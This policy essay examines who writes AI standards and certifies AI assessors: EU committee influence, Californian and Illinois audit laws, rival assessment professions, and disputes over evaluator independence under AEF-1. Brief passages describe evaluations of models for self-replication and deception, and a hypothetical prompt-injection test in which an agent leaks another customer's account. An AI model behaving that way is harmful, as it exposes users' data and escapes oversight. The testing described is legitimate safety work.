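Headcounts matter less than who drafts and who votes. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Companies can afford to pay staff to draft standards, and a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a first draft. Much of the text also comes from outside JTC 21. More than a third of the standards it was working on closely resembled international ones, and six of the seven international standards with a named editor had one from a company.

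Only national standards bodies can vote on standards the Commission has requested. The EU tightened this rule in 2022 because it worried that some multinationals had gained too many votes in ETSI, another European standards body. But each national body takes its position from its own committee, and a company can join committees in several countries. One expert described meetings where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. The Observatory counted 30 industry members among the 52 on the Dutch committee. Civil society had two of the 89 seats on the British committee and 4 per cent of those on the French one.

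Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so Microsoft didn't control those delegations' votes. But a head of delegation can influence the committee before it agrees on a position, and speaks for it at meetings.

Four organisations have a legal right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can't vote, and their funding is modest. The trade unions' confederation, ETUC, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards of every kind. But they have some influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the AI Act's most important.

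All this is reasonable evidence that company staff have more influence over the text than anyone else, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The Observatory relied heavily on anonymous interviews with people who were unhappy with the process, and it didn't compare drafts to show that a company had weakened a particular clause.

### How the Commission steers the committee

Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. According to the Commission, they attend meetings and advise on what the Act requires but don't vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and told the committee what was wrong, including problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission usually pays outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, but its own staff assess the ones for AI.

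The Commission has also rejected text that companies wanted. The Observatory's sources said American technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, as the quality management standard for the Act. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because it covers risks to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people. The dispute delayed JTC 21 by more than a year. Some interviewees thought the companies welcomed such delays, though a company that expects to need the standard would have reason to want it soon.

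Hennessy and Mügge studied more than fifty official documents and spoke to ten people off the record between October 2024 and March 2025. Their interviewees said that Commission officials had intervened when draft standards departed from the EU's AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge list these interventions among the ways the EU can control private standard-setters, but they treat the evidence cautiously because they had few sources and couldn't verify what happened in closed meetings.

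In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC suspended their normal procedure for six of the most delayed drafts and gave them to a small drafting group. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented and raise the possibility that the Commission had pressed for it, but they don't show that it did. The change sped up drafting by giving most members less say, and members in Europe and the United States complained.

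The Commission's main power is to refuse a standard. It can stop a weak one, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, but each refusal leaves companies without a standard for longer, and the Commission is already under pressure over delays. The people who write the text therefore have an advantage over any provision the Commission considers tolerable but not ideal.

Outsiders also can't easily see which of these influences prevailed. The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for the minutes, the members' affiliations and the names of consultants' clients. The European Commission replied that drafts and minutes don't form part of EU law, unlike the finished standards, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee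 needs.

That is a fair objection to excluding companies, but it doesn't justify letting consultants hide their clients. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's explanations but said important questions about transparency remained, and asked for a meeting about what the Commission could require.

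### The code of practice and its evaluators

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these rules. Developers can use the code to show that they comply, but only a harmonised standard would give them the presumption of conformity. Those that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that they do.

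Independent experts had more control over the code than they had on JTC 21. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed chairs to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several other academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. In January 2025, while the code was still in draft, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that developers had workshops with the chairs that others couldn't attend, and it expected most of the work to be done there. The objection shows that developers had better access to the chairs, but not that they got what they wanted in the final code.

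Under the Act, outside evaluators are expected to help assess the models that pose the greatest risks. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes an online workshop in July 2026 where the Office presented its proposal. Evaluators would need expertise in the relevant risks, skill in testing models, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

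The AI Office selected 20 organisations for the workshop, and 19 attended. It chose them for their experience of evaluating models and the quality of their "thought leadership" on AI governance. Those attending suggested changes to the scoring system, including the criteria for financial and managerial independence. So established evaluators advised on the test that they and any newcomers will have to pass. However, the Office kept the final decision and described its report as its current view, which may change.

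### The American laws on auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), along with AB 1405. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to check AI systems. These organisations must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

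Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, directs the system and will convene working groups to help identify safety standards. The January version, analyzed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have given much of this work to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which no longer appears in the law's title. The change leaves more to civil servants, who may depend heavily on the working groups for technical advice. The membership of those groups could therefore matter as much as the membership of JTC 21.

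The same question arises over what a verification organisation checks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analysed an earlier draft of the bill that covered two kinds of audit. In the first, the auditor checked whether a system complied with state law, and in the second, the auditor applied an "advanced safety standard". Legislators decide, at least in outline, what counts as a pass in the first kind, but whoever writes the standard decides this in the second.

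AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Customers can use a registry to see who claims to be an auditor and what rules that auditor has accepted. The registry is closer to certification than to a licence if unregistered people can still audit AI systems.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state Assembly who supported both laws, doubts that evaluators are fully independent even now, because they sign contracts with the companies they assess. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she says evaluators have told her that they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. An evaluator who accepts no fee can have the same problem, and a rule on financial independence would not prevent this, because the developer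 could still refuse access.

Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on two questions that the laws left open. One was whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. The other was whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Without such standards, two independent auditors could do very different amounts of work.

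Unlike California, Illinois has made audits compulsory. SB 315 requires them every year from 2028. This guarantees auditors a market, so they would gain more from restrictive entry rules than under a voluntary system. It also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a developer that dislikes strict audits can no longer avoid being audited.

The only federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also relies on a board committee and an outside auditor, but unlike the accord, it is legally binding. Of all these routes, the accord leaves the most power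 with the companies. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would make testing a legal requirement.

### The idea behind verification organisations

California's system grew out of a proposal for a market in private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described one version in 2023. The idea's main advocate, the nonprofit Fathom, has promoted another. Fathom also sponsored the law, SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* (2026).

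In Fathom's version, the government sets outcome standards that say how safe AI systems must be. It then licenses several verification organisations, which work out how to test for those outcomes. Developers can choose whether to join, and those that do must get certified by one of the organisations in return for partial protection from lawsuits. An organisation that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulators impose penalties on developers. The functions that McNerney's office lists for SB 813 don't include protection from lawsuits, so a developer in California may have less reason to join.

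The arrangement is meant to use the profession's knowledge without letting the profession control the goal. Officials wouldn't need to know how to test a model, and verification organisations would have a reason to invent better tests. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this separation would "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices that politics involves. For instance, an evaluator would report how often a model helps people make a weapon, and elected officials would decide what rate is too high. This division of labour also makes sense for engineers who inspect welds.

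The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks the separation would fail. He points out that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe. This is the weaker part of his case, because Freedman's arrangement could still produce more reliable findings than a government department would, even if politicians then ignored them.

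Scholl's commercial objection is more serious. Developers want assessments to be quick and cheap, and they choose who does them. An organisation that tests beyond the government's minimum will take longer and charge more, so it will lose customers to one that tests only for the minimum. Credit rating agencies also had official recognition, but a bank could still take its business to a more lenient one. A building's buyer usually wants strict fire codes, but Scholl expects some AI buyers to prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

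The government can revoke a lenient organisation's licence, as supporters of the model can point out, but it must first notice the leniency, which is difficult when disasters are rare. Suppose developers under a careful organisation have a disaster once every hundred years on average, and those under a lenient one have a disaster every fifty. After ten years the careful organisation would have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 82 per cent. The government could hardly tell them apart by results, even though the lenient one allows twice as many disasters.

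Penalties may also be too small or arrive too late. Scholl notes that the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. Governments have been reluctant to put large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. They would face the same problem in a market with only three or four verification organisations.

The government could stop developers from shopping around by assigning them to organisations at random. Scholl accepts this but argues that it would also end the competition that was meant to improve the tests. This doesn't quite follow, because organisations could compete for something other than developers' approval. An agency might plant known faults in test systems and give more of the work to the organisations that found them. But it would then need staff who understood the tests well enough to design good faults, and the model was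 supposed to spare the government from needing that expertise.

Because California's system is voluntary, a developer can also avoid a strict verification organisation by not using any. The state can give developers more reason to get certified by requiring a certificate from the companies it buys from, and insurers can require one from the companies they cover. These requirements would bring verification organisations more customers, but they would make Scholl's objection more pressing if customers could still choose among the organisations.

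## Which professions' methods AI standards adopt

Somebody must decide what counts as evidence before an auditor in Illinois or a verification organisation in California can check an AI system. An accountant would probably ask for the company's records, while a statistician would want data on how the system had treated people. A standard that accepts only one kind of evidence therefore also determines which profession gets the work. Professions are still competing for jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense, over AI assessment.

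Practitioners disagree about what the work involves. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for two research and advocacy groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included AI auditors, model evaluators and people who write standards or run training. They broadly agreed that AI assurance, the usual name for this work, should establish whether AI systems and the claims about them deserve trust. But they described such different activities that the researchers found no coherent set of practices. Some with experience in finance wanted to keep the word "audit" for its strict regulatory meaning, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

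### What each community counts as evidence

Management-system certifiers and accounting firms look mainly for documented processes. Their main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should govern the AI it builds or uses. The European Commission rejected it as a quality management standard for the AI Act. Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that it often requires only that a process exists. One AI auditor said a company could meet some criteria with either very little effort or an enormous amount.

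A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. It adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). ISO's contents list for the final draft includes clauses on conflicts of interest and staff competence. The British Standards Institution (BSI) brought British experts together to work on the standard, and a BSI director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit 'wild west' with first global standard*. The warning was reasonable, because hundreds of British firms sell AI assurance and many of them also develop AI.

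BSI has a stake in the rules for AI certifiers because it is one. BSI (2024) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, seven months before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, appeared. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) justifies specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff on the ground that the market is new. Established certifiers can usually meet such criteria more easily than newcomers, but customers also need some protection from certifiers who don't understand AI.

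Algorithmic auditors study how a system treats the people it affects, especially whether it discriminates. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes a measure called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Some interviewees thought this was a useful start, but many considered it a poor measure of risk. A tool that chose unsuitable candidates from every group at the same rate would score perfectly.

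Algorithmic auditors also use other methods. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes researchers who create fake accounts to see how a platform responds to different users. Others interview people or inspect documents. These methods can reveal harms that nobody has yet expressed as a ratio, but they are harder to repeat identically every year.

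System-safety engineers look for hazards in the whole organisation and its setting. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI. On this view, safety depends on how machines, people and procedures interact, so testing a model alone cannot establish it. Dobbe also distinguishes safety from reliability. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help somebody persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can fly safely because they train for unexpected weather.

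Dobbe objects that the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote, defines a system to include the model, the interface and the filters but not the user. He thinks AI safety has taken this narrow form because computer scientists and software engineers dominate the field and use the tools of their disciplines. Like Kwak's account of cultural capture, this explanation doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

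Frontier-model evaluators test what the most capable models can do and whether they behave dangerously. METR, a nonprofit, has tested whether a model could obtain money and computing power and use them to copy itself. Apollo Research tests models for deception. Terzis and colleagues contrast these tests with Fiddler's tests for qualities such as fairness and privacy, and argue that an assessor's choice of benchmark reflects its worldview.

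Dobbe's argument is a good reason not to treat a successful model test as proof that a particular product is safe, but a less convincing reason not to test models separately. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous in many settings, and an evaluator can discover that ability before anyone has identified all those settings. His conclusion would bring more work to system-safety engineers, but each of the four communities could gain from a standard based on its own methods.

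### One customer-service agent, four assessments

Suppose an electricity supplier uses an AI agent to deal with customers who have fallen behind on their bills. The agent runs on a general-purpose model and can read customers' accounts, offer repayment plans and schedule disconnections. The table gives one fault that each kind of assessor might find.

| Assessor | What the assessor does | What the assessor finds | What the method can miss |
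|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certifier | Reads policies and records, and interviews managers | Nobody is responsible for approving changes to the disconnection rules | Bad decisions by an agent whose paperwork is in order |
| Algorithmic auditor | Sends the agent matching requests in fluent and broken English | The agent offers repayment plans to 60% of fluent writers and 42% of the others, a ratio of 0.7 | Mistakes that affect every group equally |
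| System-safety engineer | Traces what happens to a customer who relies on a ventilator at home | The agent refers the case to a staff phone line that has closed for the night, and the disconnection goes ahead | Model behaviour that nobody thought to include in the analysis |
| Frontier-model evaluator | Hides instructions to the agent in customers' messages | The agent reveals another customer's account in 3 of 100 attempts | Harm caused by the supplier's staffing or rules |

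The ventilator case shows why reliable parts don't guarantee safety. Testing each part separately would have found nothing wrong, because the agent recognised an urgent case and referred it correctly, the phone line was open during its published hours, and the disconnection system followed its instructions.

The supplier might hire only one assessor and fix only the fault that assessor found. The assessor could then honestly certify the agent while the other three faults remained. If the supplier could choose the kind of assessor, it would have reason to pick the one who would find the fault that was cheapest to fix. That might well be the certifier, because appointing a responsible manager costs less than staffing a phone line all night.

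Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted teams with technical, legal and risk-management expertise, because few individuals are expert in all three. The researchers agree but warn that assurance firms may not be able to afford so many specialists. The specialists also need to understand one another. A lawyer on the electricity supplier's case, for example, would have to explain discrimination law well enough for a data scientist to turn it into a test.

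### Two clauses on who may sign

Suppose the law requires the supplier to obtain a certificate, and a standards committee has to decide who may sign it. The committee could write: "The lead assessor must hold a recognised accounting or audit qualification and work for a certification body that meets ISO/IEC 42006." This clause would allow qualified accountants and auditors at these bodies to sign, but would exclude the engineer who discovered the overnight disconnections, most model evaluators, and a sociologist who had spent years studying discrimination.

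An alternative clause reads: "The lead assessor must have tested at least three frontier models for dangerous capabilities before their release." A few model evaluators could sign, but hardly anyone from the other three communities could. Developers would also partly control who qualified, because they decide who sees a model before release.

Neither clause names a profession, and a committee could defend either. Auditors have experience gathering and documenting evidence, while model evaluators know how to elicit abilities that a model would not show in ordinary use. People without the right qualification could still work on the assessment as subcontractors, but the person who signs it would decide how much weight to give their findings and could leave the ventilator case out of the conclusion.

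Groves and colleagues warn against defining the profession's core knowledge too narrowly or rigidly, because assessors might then miss some risks and fall behind as the technology changes. One practitioner told them that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If the profession used an examination written for chatbots, it could therefore admit people who don't understand agents and exclude some who do.

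They also warn that without a definition, clients would have little to go on when choosing an assessor. They propose certifying assessors in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation, to which assessors could add specialisms. This would open the field to more kinds of expertise than either clause would, but the committee would still decide which tracks a lead assessor needed.

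### The credentials already on sale

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a private certification called Advanced in AI Audit. At its launch, only people with one of three audit or accounting qualifications could apply, according to Accounting Today's *ISACA offers AI audit credential*. ISACA later accepted more qualifications, according to its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. The current list includes accounting qualifications from Britain, Canada, Japan, Nigeria and several other places.

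Anyone who holds the CISA, ISACA's main qualification, can apply, but an accountant with one of the other listed titles must also work in IT audit or advice. A safety engineer with twenty years' experience would first have to earn a listed title. Applicants must then pass an exam, pay a $50 processing fee on top of the exam fee, and accept a code of ethics.

ISACA designed the credential for experienced auditors, so requiring audit experience makes sense. No law requires the credential. It would restrict competition much more if a statute or a large buyer required it, which is the step from certification to licensing that Friedman warned about.

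Other credentials draw on different professions. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) sells an AI governance credential that focuses on policy and law and has no prerequisite, according to *What is AAIA*, a page by Training Camp, which sells exam courses. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and both individuals and organisations can obtain it. BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors train people to audit algorithms. None of these credentials is mainly for system-safety engineers or frontier-model evaluators.

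Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that some form of certification or accreditation would help. They disagreed about who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. People from several organisations also thought theirs was the best one to lead the writing of standards. They may have been sincere, since people who have spent years developing a method tend to believe in it, but the interviews are unusually direct evidence of how members of a new profession think about its rules.

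One interviewee with an interest in certification admitted that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it was hard to tell which were which. Buyers who can't judge an assessor may be no better at judging the assessor's certificate, so Akerlof's problem of hidden quality remains. Experienced assessors with plenty of clients may also see no reason to take an exam, in which case the certificate could become a sign that its holder is a beginner.

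In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) expect competition between credential issuers to lower standards, because a cheaper, quicker course can attract more candidates. They want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. Friedman feared instead that members would make entry too hard. Both could be right at different times, because the issuer of a voluntary credential earns more by selling it to more people, but once the law requires the credential, existing holders gain from keeping others out.

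### How audit laws favour accounting firms

A law can favour one profession without mentioning qualifications. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an annual independent audit, which covers risks to democracy and fundamental rights as well as illegal content. Terzis and colleagues predicted that much of this work would go to the Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

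Terzis and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns conflicts of interest. The EU's detailed rules for these audits generally exclude firms that have sold the platform related services, such as consultancy. But a sentence added after the first draft says that these provisions should not exclude a firm that already audits the platform's finances. Terzis and colleagues call this an invitation to the Big Four accounting firms. The sentence does help those firms, but the researchers don't show who asked for it.

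The rules also borrow the language of financial auditing. Auditors must reach their opinion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which means they are fairly confident but don't guarantee that they are right. Accountants have a shared, if vague, understanding of this phrase, but it is easier to apply to a company's revenue than to a platform's effect on an election. Booking.com objected that other fields generally use it for highly quantitative subjects, and Google feared that different auditors would interpret it differently.

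If part of the audit proves too difficult, the auditor can leave it out and explain why. Terzis and colleagues worry that firms used to standardised checks will leave out the social questions, which are often the most important. An accounting firm can also hire specialists for the parts it doesn't understand, but they may want more work from the firm, and the firm can bury an awkward finding in its report.

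The platform also influences the method by making the first proposal for the auditor's benchmarks, and an auditor who has comments on them can still give a positive opinion. In Britain, the Online Safety Act instead lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a report from a "skilled person" whom it has appointed or approved. The Act contains little about that person's independence, which therefore depends largely on Ofcom's choice.

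Accountants have benefited before from laws that required their expertise. Terzis and colleagues recount that founders of Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British railway law requiring a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised, and the firms became major railway auditors. The profession then spent more than a century resisting laws that would tell auditors how to audit, evidently preferring laws that created demand for audits but left the method to auditors.

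One AI auditor told Groves and colleagues that handing the market to the Big Four was "pretty much what's happened so far" under the Digital Services Act. This supports the prediction only weakly, because it is the opinion of one person who may compete with the Big Four. The explanation may also be innocent, since few other organisations have enough staff for an annual audit of a platform with hundreds of millions of users. A government that wanted more choice could let different specialists audit different risks and publish each report in full.

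### Required review by a licensed human

Established professions are also deciding how AI may be used in their own fields. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article promoting a method for checking AI-assisted architectural work, compares statements from four American bodies, including the architects' professional institute, the council of architectural licensing boards and NSPE, the engineers' society that once banned competitive bidding. The statements differ in legal force. All four bodies expect a qualified human to review AI output, but none of the statements creates a nationally binding method for that review.

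The requirement extends an existing one. An architect's seal on drawings attests that a licensed person had responsible control over them, meaning enough authority and knowledge to direct and evaluate the work, not just to sign it at the end. The architect doesn't need to understand how an AI tool works internally but must be able to test its output and refuse to approve it.

Legal 500 gives an example of what could go wrong without such a review. A language model drafts a study of the fire resistance a building's frame needs. It mixes the local code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a provision that doesn't exist. Nobody looks up the citation, and the architect seals the drawings. A competent reviewer with a copy of the code could have caught the error in minutes, but the people who will use the building can't check it.

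On the protectionist reading, the same rule guarantees architects a fee however cheap and accurate the software becomes. Because the rule is a method standard, a company would still have to pay an architect even if it could show that its software made fewer mistakes than architects do. The American Medical Association's campaign to keep nurse practitioners under physicians' supervision can also be read as protectionist.

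Some details of the architects' approach fit the safety explanation better. Legal 500 says the amount of review should depend on how hard the output is to check and how serious a mistake would be. A profession interested only in fees would have less reason to allow light review of harmless documents. Legal 500 also says that accepting output without evaluating it is not responsible control, so a quick signature isn't enough.

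Researchers could test this directly by giving the same AI-drafted documents, with known errors, to licensed architects, trained reviewers without a licence and a separate software checker, and counting the errors each caught. Suppose 1,000 documents contain 50 serious errors, and architects find 45 of them at $400 a document while unlicensed reviewers find 42 at $100. Requiring architects would cost an extra $300,000 and catch three more errors, so it would be worth the money if a missed error did more than $100,000 of damage on average.

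The test should also reproduce normal working conditions, because an architect with a deadline may trust the software and skim. If architects caught only 30 errors in practice, the unlicensed reviewers would be cheaper and safer. Data on how long real reviews take and how often reviewers change anything would be useful. If reviewers rarely make changes, the drafts could be good or nobody could be reading them, and planted errors would help to tell which.

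Supporters could reply that a licence also makes somebody accountable, since the state can revoke it if an architect approves dangerous work. This is an advantage over an anonymous reviewer. But the law could also hold a software company liable for errors and require it to carry insurance, so accountability alone doesn't show that the reviewer has to be an architect.

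## Whether AI evaluators are writing rules that favour themselves

Unlike architects, the people who test frontier AI models have no licence to protect, and until recently they had no common rules. In December 2025 a group of them published a standard for their own work, called AEF-1. In September 2026 the same group told AI companies what terms to offer evaluators. Both documents are voluntary, but officials in Brussels, California and Illinois who need a definition of an independent evaluator may well borrow from them.

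### The standard and the letter

Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, counts twelve member organisations. Evaluators helped write AEF-1, the standard for judging their own independence. Staff at the nonprofit METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

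AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of AEF-1's clauses. The company that provides the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that the company's competitors hold in the evaluator. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

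The standard, AEF-1, also covers working conditions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end got four days, a fifth of the time the standard suggests.

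SecureBio could still use the standard because it published the shortfall. AEF-1 works as a disclosure rule, at least on timing. It helps readers judge how far to trust an evaluation but doesn't stop a company from offering poor terms or an evaluator from accepting them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, is more demanding. The leaders of several AI companies had just called for embedded evaluators, and the signatories set out five conditions for making such evaluators credible.

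| Subject | What the signatories want |
|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no reward that depends on the findings |
| Variety | Several evaluating organisations with different expertise, free to report where they disagree |
| Publication | Open methods, findings and terms of access, with temporary redactions only for interests such as security and privacy |
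| Retaliation | Protection from hostile lawsuits, and funding that continues after unflattering findings |
| Access | The same systems, data and staff that senior employees doing similar assessments can reach |

The letter cites evaluations by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early uses of AEF-1. One of these organisations founded the forum and another helped write the standard, so their use of it is little evidence that outsiders consider it fair. The letter has broader support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; and the heads of organisations that might do the embedded work. Transluce later put the number of signatories at more than 200.

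### The charge of manufactured independence

In his first post, in November 2026, Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into AI safety. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money had set up the inspectors.

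Transluce says it gets only about 20 per cent of its funding from earned revenue and depends on donors for the rest. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main programmes in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to meet demand.

But reliance on donors doesn't show that a donor has influenced a report, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim to have found such a case. He says he is concerned less with anyone's intentions than with the structure and whether the public can be expected to trust it. He built his map of the connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report errors.

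What these donors would want is also unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer mild findings about Anthropic and harsh ones about OpenAI, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings about both. Shared donors seem more likely to affect which dangers evaluators look for. METR's new programme of risk assessments, for example, concentrates on humans losing control of AI systems, but an organisation with different funders might have started with discrimination or fraud.

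People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second post calling the evaluations "clearly captured". This post is more useful than the first because it makes claims about particular clauses, which readers can compare with what evaluators have disclosed.

### Testing the alleged loopholes

The question about simultaneous employment is the weakest clause, because an evaluator who left OpenAI last week or hopes to start there next month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman points out that medical and scientific journals normally ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

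In its progress report for September to November 2025, which also mentions its work on AEF-1, METR announced that it had hired a senior economist whose most recent job was at OpenAI. If the economist had helped to assess an OpenAI model the following week, the checklist's question on employment would not have revealed the previous job.

Bak-Coleman's other example is a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators had been talking to Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question on employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman's complaint is that this answer was technically correct. However, his source for the job talks is METR's own published disclosures. The employment question didn't require METR to disclose the conflict, though the general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably did. A less careful evaluator might answer only the specific questions.

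Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 prohibits control by the company under assessment but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

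This conflict would work differently from the others, because an assessor who wanted to please Anthropic would have reason to be too harsh on OpenAI. Hydrolevel's experience with the boiler code shows that such a conflict can do real damage. The September letter goes further than AEF-1 because its signatories object to ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, not only the one under assessment. However, a small investment might not count as ownership or governance.

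The third complaint is that AEF-1 is too lenient about families, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation group with money from the charity of one of the company's investors. While he is assessing the company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

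Ties of this kind exist, though the known ones are less dramatic. NPR reports that METR disclosed working in a shared research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such employees. Kwak would expect people in this position to absorb one another's views without noticing. Here too, METR disclosed more than the checklist's specific questions seem to require, so adding questions about such ties to AEF-1 would burden METR very little.

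His objection about future access is the most serious, and the hardest to fix by rewriting the standard. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. METR has said that this access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Disclosing the incentive lets readers take it into account but doesn't remove it.

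The letter's ban on rewards that depend on the findings would not remove it either, just as such a ban would not have stopped banks from switching rating agencies. The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, such as lawsuits and lost funding. A lawsuit against an evaluator would be easy to spot, but retaliation would be much harder to prove if the company invited a different evaluator next time.

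### What a shortage of experts can excuse

Evaluators have a good reason for allowing some of these ties. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's verification law, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, said that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also says that few organisations can do the work. If evaluators refused to hire anyone who had worked at an AI company, they would lose many of the people who know how these companies train and test their models.

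This is a reason to let former employees take part, but it doesn't explain why a standard wouldn't require evaluators to disclose their previous jobs, since disclosure excludes nobody. A standard could also limit their role. Bak-Coleman cites the conflict rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help design tests of an OpenAI model and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

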